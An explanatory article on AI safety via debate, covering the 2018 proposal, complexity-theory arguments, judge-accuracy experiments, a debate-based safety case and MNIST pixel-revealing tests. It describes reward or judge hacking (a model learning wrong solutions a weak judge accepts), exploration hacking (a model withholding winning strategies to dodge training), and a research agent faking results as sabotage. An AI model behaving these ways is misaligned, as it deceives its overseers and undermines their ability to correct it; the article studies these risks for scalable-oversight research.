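# Experimental tests of AI safety via debate

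## The 2018 proposal and how its experiments are set up

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems to answer questions when their supervisors cannot check the answers unaided. Two copies of a system argue before a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do, and training rewards each copy only for winning the judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They supported it with a theorem from complexity theory and one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. They left the question of whether it would work with human judges and practical AI systems to later experiments.

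### Rewarding work that the supervisor cannot check

Much of a language model's behaviour comes from training it to raise its reward, a score given to each output. How hard it is to supply that score depends on the task. Irving and colleagues start with a robot gripper picking up a block, which a person can demonstrate. A person cannot demonstrate a backflip in a strange robot body, but can recognise a good one and so can still score the attempts. In harder tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism may be wrong, so somebody has to check the criticism, and then the criticism of that criticism. Continuing this process leads to the game of debate.

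The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares a 2016 definition, in which the difficulty is that human oversight is scarce, with a 2022 definition, in which the difficulty is that systems may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. Debate experiments mainly address the second difficulty. The same paper finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

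In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it based on the verdicts of a weaker model, which judged alone and had no answer key. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward is based on a judge's verdicts.

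### The debate game

The simplest version has two debaters and five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

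For step 4, the 2018 paper suggests giving the judge the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Feeling certain is no reason for the judge to stop, since the judge may have felt just as certain two statements earlier.

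The debaters never mention most of what bears on the choice, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. They also can't switch answers partway through. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Hawaii", she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and the judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only because both players pick their strongest move at every fork. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who could not evaluate a single professional move can still learn from the final score which player is probably stronger.

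The game differs from "multi-agent debate". *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines it as a process in which several models read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and choose the final answer by majority vote, with no judge.

"AI safety via debate" relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and it treats whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it does hold, the hope is that two debaters who each play the best reply to the other will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The hope is also that training a system against copies of itself will get close to that state and produce a system about as capable as one trained without safeguards. The paper proves that perfect play lets a judge limited to fast computations settle any question in the large class called PSPACE, but this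 theorem does not establish the claim for people or for language models.

If the claim fails, debate works against its purpose, because debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge and a lie that nobody can refute may be very convincing. Irving and colleagues concede that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They reply that the opponent has every incentive to expose the lie, and that systems trained without an opponent can already learn to fool whatever scores them.

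### A way of training, mostly tested as a way of judging

In the proposal, debates happen during training, and the user need never see one. "AI safety via debate" states that "at test time it suffices to stop after step 2", when the model has received a question and given its answer. The later steps set the reward used to train the model to answer. People need not judge every training debate either, since developers can train another model to predict human verdicts and use it to judge most of them.

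Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe Google DeepMind's version in the same terms in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The post shares its title with the paper on the mathematics runs. At deployment they keep only the first debater's opening answer. They also accept that the second debater may lie, like a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt, as long as the pressure makes the first debater's answers correct. This is more modest than the 2018 hope that both debaters would end up honest.

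Most later experiments test something different, namely whether reading a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, says this of the published work in general. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) says it of its own tests, which prompted existing models to debate and trained none of them. The two questions are connected because the judge's verdict is the reward in training. If judges of debates do no better than chance, the reward gives the debaters little to learn from. Good verdicts are less conclusive, because the debaters in such a test haven't practiced exploiting the judge, and the theory promises accurate supervision only for debaters whose training against the judge has converged.

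In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the theoretical literature, which mostly analyses how debaters would play before a judge they already know and leaves out how they would learn to play that way. A winning strategy can exist even if a learner cannot find it. They construct cases in which two opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

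### Where the experiments differ

Debate is meant for supervising systems stronger than the judge, so every experiment needs some way of putting the judge at a disadvantage. In 2018 few AI systems outperformed people at anything one could usefully debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested substituting extra knowledge for greater ability by showing the debaters something hidden from the judge. Experiments with this information gap usually take questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and let only the debaters read the text. In experiments with a capability gap, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at the task. The size of the capability gap varies a good deal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used one pair of models that solved 74% and 65% of a set of programming problems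 alone, and another pair that solved 62.5% and 12.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles.

The kind of gap affects what a good result means. A debater can often close an information gap by quoting the right sentence, and in many of these experiments software confirms that the quotation is genuine. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of debate's reported gains come from this retrieval of evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Lechner and colleagues expect an AI system's advantage over people to come more from knowing facts about the world that people have not learned than from raw computation, which sounds closer to an information gap. But a judge will rarely have a verified quotation to settle a fact that no person knows.

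Experimenters also decide who picks the answers. With assigned sides, they tell one debater to defend the right answer and the other to defend a wrong one. Irving and colleagues did this in their experiment and recommended it for human debaters, who might otherwise both be inclined to be honest. The reasoning is that if the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy. But assigning sides departs from the proposal, in which debaters choose what to argue and nobody has to lie. In a proposer and critic design, one debater gives its own answer and the other assesses or attacks it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. In the 2026 mathematics runs of Kenton and colleagues, the critic's share of the reward grew only as more of the judge's votes went against the proposer, whether or not the answer was correct. The 2024 tests include a halfway version, "open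 debate", in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it.

The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Using models makes it practical to collect many more decisions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. In many studies the weaker model stands in for a human supervisor, but as that paper's title indicates, the two can respond differently to debate, so results from model judges may not hold for people. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use a model judge because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is far too much for a person to judge quickly. They expect current models to supply the reward for future ones, while people design the rules and audit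 the results, so their model judge is not a stand-in for a person.

Most studies only prompt the debaters and don't train them. An easy step towards training is best-of-N, which means drawing N outputs and keeping the one that scores highest, usually for persuasiveness. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) drew up to 16 arguments for each turn this way in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Like training, selection pushes the debaters towards whatever wins, but it leaves the model unchanged. Arcadia Alignment points out that best-of-N therefore cannot show how a habit learned on one question carries over to others, and training might teach the debaters a trick that fools the judge on every question.

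Studies also differ in whose accuracy they report. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right, and answer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answer is right, whatever the judge decides. Suppose a proposer answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the judge approves every answer, judge accuracy is 80%. If a critic then learns to persuade the judge to reject every answer, judge accuracy drops to 20%, while answer accuracy is still 80%. Arcadia Alignment cares more about answer accuracy, since a developer would go on to use the trained proposer. Studies that assign sides can't measure answer accuracy, because the experimenters chose the answers.

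The table shows the main choices in seven of the studies. One of them is *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited people, many of them from a university debate team, to argue about stories.

| Study | Gap | Format | Judge | Debaters | Accuracy of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | information | assigned sides | people | people; a prompted model | judge |
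| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | information | assigned sides | people; models | prompted, best-of-N | judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | both kinds, by task | assigned sides; open debate | models | prompted, best-of-N | judge |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | capability | proposer and critic | models | prompted | judge |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | capability | proposer and critic | models | prompted, best-of-N | answers |
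| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | capability | proposer and critic | model | trained | judge and answers |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | capability | assigned sides | people; models | prompted | judge |

### What debate has to beat

A judge accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how the judge would have done without the debate. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers with no help. When the experiment hides a text from the judge, researchers often also measure the accuracy of a judge who can read it, which serves as a ceiling. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

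Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to test whether the second debater contributes anything, which direct answering does not show. A single consultant argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time, and nobody argues against it. The judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of the standard practice of training models on human ratings. If raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a similar position.

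Because the consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. If 100 questions with two possible answers are each run twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with the consultant defending the wrong one, this judge gets 100 of the 200 verdicts right. A judge who believes the consultant 70% of the time, regardless of whether the consultant is right, gets 70 verdicts right when the consultant is right and 30 when the consultant is wrong, which is also 100 out of 200. In general, if the consultant persuades the judge with the same probability *p* on either side, accuracy is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½. The judge can beat 50% only by believing the consultant more often when the consultant is right.

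In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself. In the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant model chose correctly on 84% of the text questions that came without a hidden article. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 84% on those questions, compared with 50% in ordinary consultancy, but would be wrong whenever the consultant was wrong. Researchers disagree about which version is the fairer opponent for debate. To address this, Kenton and colleagues also reported the judge's accuracy separately for the questions on which the consultant chose wrongly, where a supervisor's help matters most.

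## What the complexity argument proves and what it assumes

Beating a baseline shows that debate helped particular judges with particular questions. The reason to expect debate to help with questions far beyond the judge's ability comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues used it to work out how much a weak but reliable judge could learn from two very strong debaters.

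### From P to PSPACE

A "problem" here means a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this number prime?" for every possible number. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, doubling the length multiplies the number of steps by four. In an exponential algorithm, one extra binary digit can double the number of steps.

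NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. One example is deciding whether a logical formula has an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes it true. Finding such an assignment may take an enormous search, but anyone given one can check it by substituting the values into the formula.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the computer can reuse its memory, it can take exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues give as examples perfect play in Go with a turn limit and the simulation of a physical process over exponentially many steps, provided the description of its current state stays small. PSPACE contains all of NP, which contains all of P. Complexity theorists widely believe that PSPACE is by far the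 largest of the three.

To connect these classes to debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. If *H* answers a question *q* alone, it can settle only problems in P. They compare this to supervised learning, in which a model copies answers that people can already supply. If a model offers evidence *x* and *H* checks it, the answer is yes when there is an *x* that *H* accepts, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). This setup can settle problems in NP, and they compare it to reinforcement learning, in which a person scores what the model produces.

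Debate adds an opponent. Alice picks *x* to make *H* answer yes, and Bob, who has seen *x*, picks *y* to make it answer no. Alice can force a yes only if there is some *x* for which *H* answers yes whatever *y* Bob picks, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Choosing a holiday destination has this form. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best one, because Bob would answer any other choice with a better one. The outcome therefore depends on all the destinations even though the judge compares only two.

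| Statements in the debate | Formula | What it asks | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | Does the judge say yes unaided? | P |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | Is there evidence the judge accepts? | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Is there a claim that survives every reply? | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number *n* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | Can Alice win an exchange of *n* statements? | ΣₙP |
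| a number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | the same, with more terms | Can Alice win a long exchange? | PSPACE |

The bottom row is Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

The proof starts from a textbook result that every problem in PSPACE has the form in the last row: the answer to *q* is yes exactly when ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) is true, for some polynomial-time *H*. In the debate, *H* is the judge, Alice chooses every *x* that follows an ∃, and Bob chooses every *x* that follows a ∀. If the answer is yes, the formula is true, which means Alice has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on until *H* outputs 1. If the answer is no, the formula is false, which means Bob has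 a winning reply to everything Alice might try. So with perfect play, the side defending the right answer wins.

Debates of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer with modest memory could play through every possible debate one at a time, storing only the current branch, and work out which side can force a win.

### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each step she must say how many lie in each half of the disputed range, and Bob points to the half where her number is false.

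| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her split | True split | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice would have lost with any other split too, because her counts for the two halves must add up to her previous claim, which the judge can check, and two true counts can't add up to a false total. If she had said six and given true counts at every split, Bob would have had only true claims to attack.

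Doubling the range adds one halving. A debate about the first 1,024 numbers takes ten halvings, and one about the first million or so takes 20. For 2ⁿ numbers, the judge checks *n* sums and tests one number, while someone working through the list alone would test all 2ⁿ. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite still needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For *n* = 100, that is about a million billion steps, while the judge checks 100 sums and tests one number.

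### A judge made to fit the problem

Irving and colleagues choose the judge after they know the problem. For counting primes, they choose one who can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. A developer who wants to use debate has to work with whatever abilities human judges already have.

Debate with perfect play returns whatever answer follows from the judge's own views. Suppose the judge believes that 15 is prime. Alice can claim seven primes and win, because Bob can only challenge her by following the false count into smaller and smaller halves of the range. That leads to 15, where the judge agrees with Alice. If she claims the true total of six, Bob can steer the debate to 15, and she loses for saying that it is not prime. So the winning answer is seven, the correct total if 15 were prime, and stronger debaters would only make this result more certain.

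Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". They do not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve everything in PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that supervision need not be the bottleneck. In principle, the capacity of the models and the developers' ability to train them could set the limit instead.

Lechner and colleagues doubt that an AI system's advantage will be mainly computational. They base this on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a quantum version of the standard theoretical computer can efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows. If the thesis holds, an AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems, no matter how far it surpasses people. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve such instances, they think it has probably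 learned something about the instances that nature produces.

### Five conditions for carrying the argument over

The theorem supports debate in practice only as far as five conditions hold, and an experiment can meet some of them while missing others.

The theorem assumes that the judge, *H*, lacks only computing power. *H* reads the whole question and knows the relevant rules, but cannot search through all the possibilities. Irving and colleagues extend the game to questions too big for a person to take in, such as one about a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, by letting the debaters reveal small parts of the material. The revealed parts must be genuine, because a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Experiments that hide a story but verify the debaters' quotations come close to this extension, although a judge with two genuine quotations still doesn't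 know what is in the rest of the story. Experiments in which the judge is a weaker model than the debaters look closer to the theorem itself, but a weaker model may also lack knowledge or misread the question, which is different from running out of computing time.

Both debaters also have to play nearly as well as possible. If Bob points to a true half even once, he misses the lie, because Alice can defend everything that remains in dispute. Debates with more halvings save the judge more work, but they also give Bob more chances to make this mistake. If he finds the false half nine times out of ten, he catches the lie in 66% of debates with four halvings, in 12% with 20, and almost never with a hundred. To catch nine lies in ten over a hundred halvings, he would have to choose correctly about 99.9% of the time at each one.

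The complexity argument assumes that debaters can narrow a dispute to a small claim. Counting suits this well, because if a total is wrong, the count for some part of it must be wrong too. A simulation that follows fixed rules can also be narrowed this way: Alice states the situation after *n* steps and after half that many, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues think that most long arguments are long because they branch. When an argument seems to be one long sequence, a debater can state the conclusion of its first half, and the opponent can choose which half to examine. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) raises two worries about this. A system may know some truths only from having met many examples, with no chain of steps behind them. Debaters might also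 use a term in different senses in different sub-claims, so that each sub-claim passes inspection while the whole argument is false.

The judge must be right about the last claim, however far the dispute narrows. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training. Consistent errors, such as those from bias or emotion, are more serious because training rewards debaters for steering the judge towards them. Experiments with juries, or with judges who start with mistaken beliefs, give the most direct evidence about this condition.

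The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest side can always work out its winning moves. To count the primes among the first 2³⁰⁰ numbers truthfully, Alice would need something like 2¹⁵⁰ steps, far more than any computer could manage, while the judge would need only 300 sums and one primality test. Bob would face the same problem, since he has to know which half of a false count is wrong. Making up a plausible false total takes almost no computation. When neither side can work out the truth, an honest winning strategy still exists in theory, but the debaters can't carry it out.

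### Cheaper honesty and less reading

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented protocols in which the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of computing steps, even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many. "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater stay within polynomial limits. The protocols also handle computations that involve chance, which the 2018 method of halving a simulation could not.

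In exchange, the guarantee covers fewer problems. The honest debater has to carry out the computation in dispute, so a long but feasible computation must be able to settle the problem, with some human judgement along the way. Counting the primes among 2³⁰⁰ numbers no longer qualifies, because no known method is feasible. The honest debater must also be able to spell the computation out, and a dishonest debater may respond to that demand with an obfuscated argument, a long one with a flaw that neither side can locate. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, is intended to deal with such arguments.

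Debate also takes up the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. The debate itself may be far longer than the part the judge reads.

The complexity argument's main technique is cross-examination. A computation can be represented as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, then checks whether the output follows from the inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, the pointer takes log₂ *s* bits and the values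 take three more. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out the steps that lead from the transcript to a verdict, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. A judge can then decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. (Strictly, the result covers a slightly larger class called PSPACE/poly, in which the judge may also use short fixed advice for each question length.) No protocol could do much better. If a judge reads ℓ bits, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ positions, even if the judge chooses each bit in light of those before. So if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, ℓ must be at least log₂ *n*.

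Twenty-three bits are less than three letters of ordinary text, and a person can seldom judge so small a fragment without its surroundings. The result is therefore better read as a limit on what theory requires than as an estimate of human working time. It also still assumes all-powerful debaters, since one must write out the enormous record and the other must find the error in it. Because the judge reads so little, a mistake about any of it can change the outcome.

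### What debaters must learn

Lechner and colleagues model debaters who have to learn how to win. Questions arrive one at a time, the proposer gives a yes-or-no answer, and the two sides argue. After each debate, they see only the verdict. They don't know the judge's decision rule and are never told the true answer.

Theorists usually assume that each debater tries to lose as few rounds as possible. Lechner and colleagues show that this goal gives the critic no guidance when critics are judged by their worst case. The proposer might always give the right answer and support it with an argument that no reply can defeat. Every critic loses every round against that proposer, so by this standard a critic that never objects is as good as any other.

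In their example, the same question is asked every round. The proposer chooses between two answers and two arguments. One argument is conclusive and forces the true verdict, while the other leaves the verdict to the critic's reply. Neither debater knows which is which. A proposer that sticks with whatever wins has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the critic echoes that answer, the judge approves it and the proposer repeats the mistake forever, so on average the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds. If the critic always argues for the opposite answer, the proposer loses every round in which it makes a mistake. It loses only 1.5 rounds in total on average, so its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long the process runs.

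The remedy is to judge the critic by regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. Let *T* be the number of rounds and *U* the number in which the proposer gives the right answer with an irrefutable argument. None of those *U* rounds contains a mistake, so there are at most *T* − *U* mistakes. Exactly one debater loses each round, so *T* equals the proposer's losses plus the critic's losses. It follows that

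mistakes ≤ proposer's losses + (critic's losses − *U*).

The term in brackets is the critic's regret. If both terms on the right stay small, the proposer must answer correctly most of the time.

A critic rewarded for each win, as is usual in training, would probably learn to object in this example, because objecting wins rounds that echoing loses. So the example shows a gap in the theoretical guarantee more than a likely failure of training. Their case in which only cooperating debaters learn is harder to dismiss, because competing debaters can get half of all questions wrong even when they minimise regret, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

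Work by Lechner and colleagues also suggests that requiring the judge to be right about the last claim is more demanding for training than for judging. Suppose the best possible learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but the actual judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels over time. In debate learning, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*, even when the debaters cooperate. Lechner and colleagues proved a matching upper limit of 16*kd* expected mistakes. These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm, but debaters searching for a judge's weak spots may push training in that direction.

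### From the theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data centre, and the company resets the centre after each assignment. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, by which they mean that it gives correct answers. Their argument rests on four claims:

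1. Training has brought the debaters close to a state in which neither could do better by changing its policy.
2. In any such state, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting above a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Experiments can partly support the claim about training, since developers can check whether further training still brings gains. A harder problem is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A critic might never use a good objection, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer, continuing to train the critic against it, and checking whether the proposer's reward falls. If it hardly falls, the proposer's earlier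 success probably did not depend on the critic holding back. But they say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and call this a major gap. They would also need a proof that suitable debaters with realistic computing power exist.

The claim about wrong answers needs both proof and experiment. Buhl and colleagues imagine a huge procedure that produces every argument and counter-argument and asks a judge about every branch. A proof would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure. Experiments could then show how often the judges at the ends of the branches are right. In mathematics, researchers could run trial debates and compare the verdicts with known answers, though good results may not carry over to questions without known answers. Most judge-accuracy experiments make this kind of comparison, but Buhl and colleagues criticize the earlier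 ones for relying heavily on QuALITY and seldom splitting a question into many levels of sub-questions.

The 2018 theorem does not cover the remaining claims. To keep the error rate low, developers have to keep running debates about the agent's work and retraining it while it is in use. They also have to keep the stakes of each action low. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and errs in 0.1% of them, the developers should assume that about ten could be deliberate sabotage. They then have to show, by analysing possible attacks, that serious sabotage would take many more than ten. Tests of judge accuracy provide little evidence about how many it would take. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, but they expect better techniques to help.

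### Systems far beyond the judge

The sketch assumes a system only slightly better than people. Buhl and colleagues accept that the low-stakes assumption will probably fail for the most dangerous systems. They hope that careful use of early systems could produce the alignment research needed for later ones.

Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated how hard that larger task is for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying that he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. He was by then chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organisation working on the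 alignment of superintelligence.

The theorem gives some support to Irving's optimism. It places no upper limit on the debaters' ability, so a wide gap between debaters and judge is not in itself an objection, and a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. But a wider gap makes the judge's remaining errors easier to find and exploit, and makes it harder for developers to tell whether a model is playing its best. Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, and it could be true even if a sound protocol exists, because a laboratory would still have to establish that the protocol's conditions held before relying on the system.

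## The first experiment, with programs revealing pixels to a classifier

In 2018 language models could not hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues ran their first test with images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a digit that was hidden from the judge and took turns revealing single pixels of it. After four or six pixels, the judge decided which digit it was. The programs could not lie about a pixel's value, but they could choose which pixels to reveal.

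### How the game works

The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained in advance and then left unchanged. During training it saw six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (parts of the pen stroke) from each image and learned to name the digit. It reached 59.4% accuracy, and a second judge, trained on four pixels, reached 48.2%. Random guessing would give about 10%.

Training the judge together with the players would have spoiled the test, because someone would have had to supply the right digits during the games, and debate is supposed to work without that help. Joint training can also produce a private code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives an example in which a program picks out a fish in images of one class and a fruit in images of the other. Neither object is evidence for either class, but a cooperating classifier can still infer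 the class from which object the program picked.

One player is honest and argues for the right digit, while the other lies and argues for a wrong one. Each names its digit, and they then take turns revealing pixels until each has revealed two or three. The judge gives all ten digits a score, and the player whose digit has the higher score wins. In an example from the blog post by Irving and colleagues, the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve to make the image look like a 6. The honest player reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank, and the judge picks 5.

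Each player chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, and does no learning. Before every move, it tries 10,000 continuations, checks the judge's verdict at the end of each, and spends more of its tries on moves that have done well so far.

### Committing to a lie

Irving and colleagues tested two versions of the game. In one, the liar has to commit to a digit at the start. In the other, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. The table gives the share of images on which the honest player won.

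| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | First to move | Liar free to switch | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar who is free to change answers can start by making a 5 look like a 6, then switch to an 8 once the honest player has shown the top right corner. The honest player therefore has to rule out nine wrong digits with the same two or three pixels. When the liar can switch, debate with four pixels and the honest player moving first barely improves on random pixels. If the liar has to commit to one digit, the honest player can choose pixels that refute it. The holiday debate also forbids switching answers.

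In the committed version, the judge compares only two digits, which could make the task too easy. Irving and colleagues therefore played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. If the same pixels appeared in all nine games, the true digit would need the highest score of all ten to beat every lie. A correct answer on random pixels requires the same thing, so the comparison with 59.4% is reasonable. Tree search is partly random, so a liar with nine attempts can also win by luck. Averaging three games for each lie, as in the table, reduces this effect. Without the averaging, the honest player won on 87.7% of images with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

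The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. When it saw random pixels instead, its mistakes showed no such pattern. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the rules let players reveal only nonzero pixels, the ones that contain ink. An 8 has strokes almost everywhere a 5 does, plus a few more. The honest player could refute the 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an extra stroke should be, but the rules forbid this. Debates about a hidden text have a similar weakness, since a debater cannot show that a sentence is missing from the text by quoting it.

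### Selection or opposition

These results compare pixels chosen by two opponents with pixels chosen at random, so they don't show whether the opposition mattered. A single player choosing pixels might have helped the judge just as much. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image contains more convincing pixels for the truth than for any lie. If so, careful selection could help even when the player isn't trying to reveal the truth.

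Ruzak (2026), in *my personal research agenda version 1*, added the missing baseline, a consultant playing alone. Ruzak divided each MNIST image into 36 squares and showed the judge four of them. The consultant searched for the combination of digit and squares that the judge scored highest. This is a form of open consultancy, except that the consultant chose its answer by how well it could convince the judge. In the debates, a proposer picked a digit and an opponent chose half of the squares shown, aiming to lower that digit's score.

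| Who chooses the four squares | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nobody (random squares) | 59.3% |
| consultant | 89.8% |
| proposer picks two, then opponent picks two | 94.8% |
| proposer and opponent alternate, one square at a time | 95.0% |
| helper supporting the answer of a classifier that sees the whole image | 99.1% |

The figures for the consultant and the debates measure answer accuracy. Debate gains about 36 percentage points over random squares, but a consultant with no opponent gains 30 of those points. Adding an opponent still helps, cutting the error rate from about 10% to 5%. Comparing debate only with random pixels, as in 2018, would make all 36 points look like the effect of debate.

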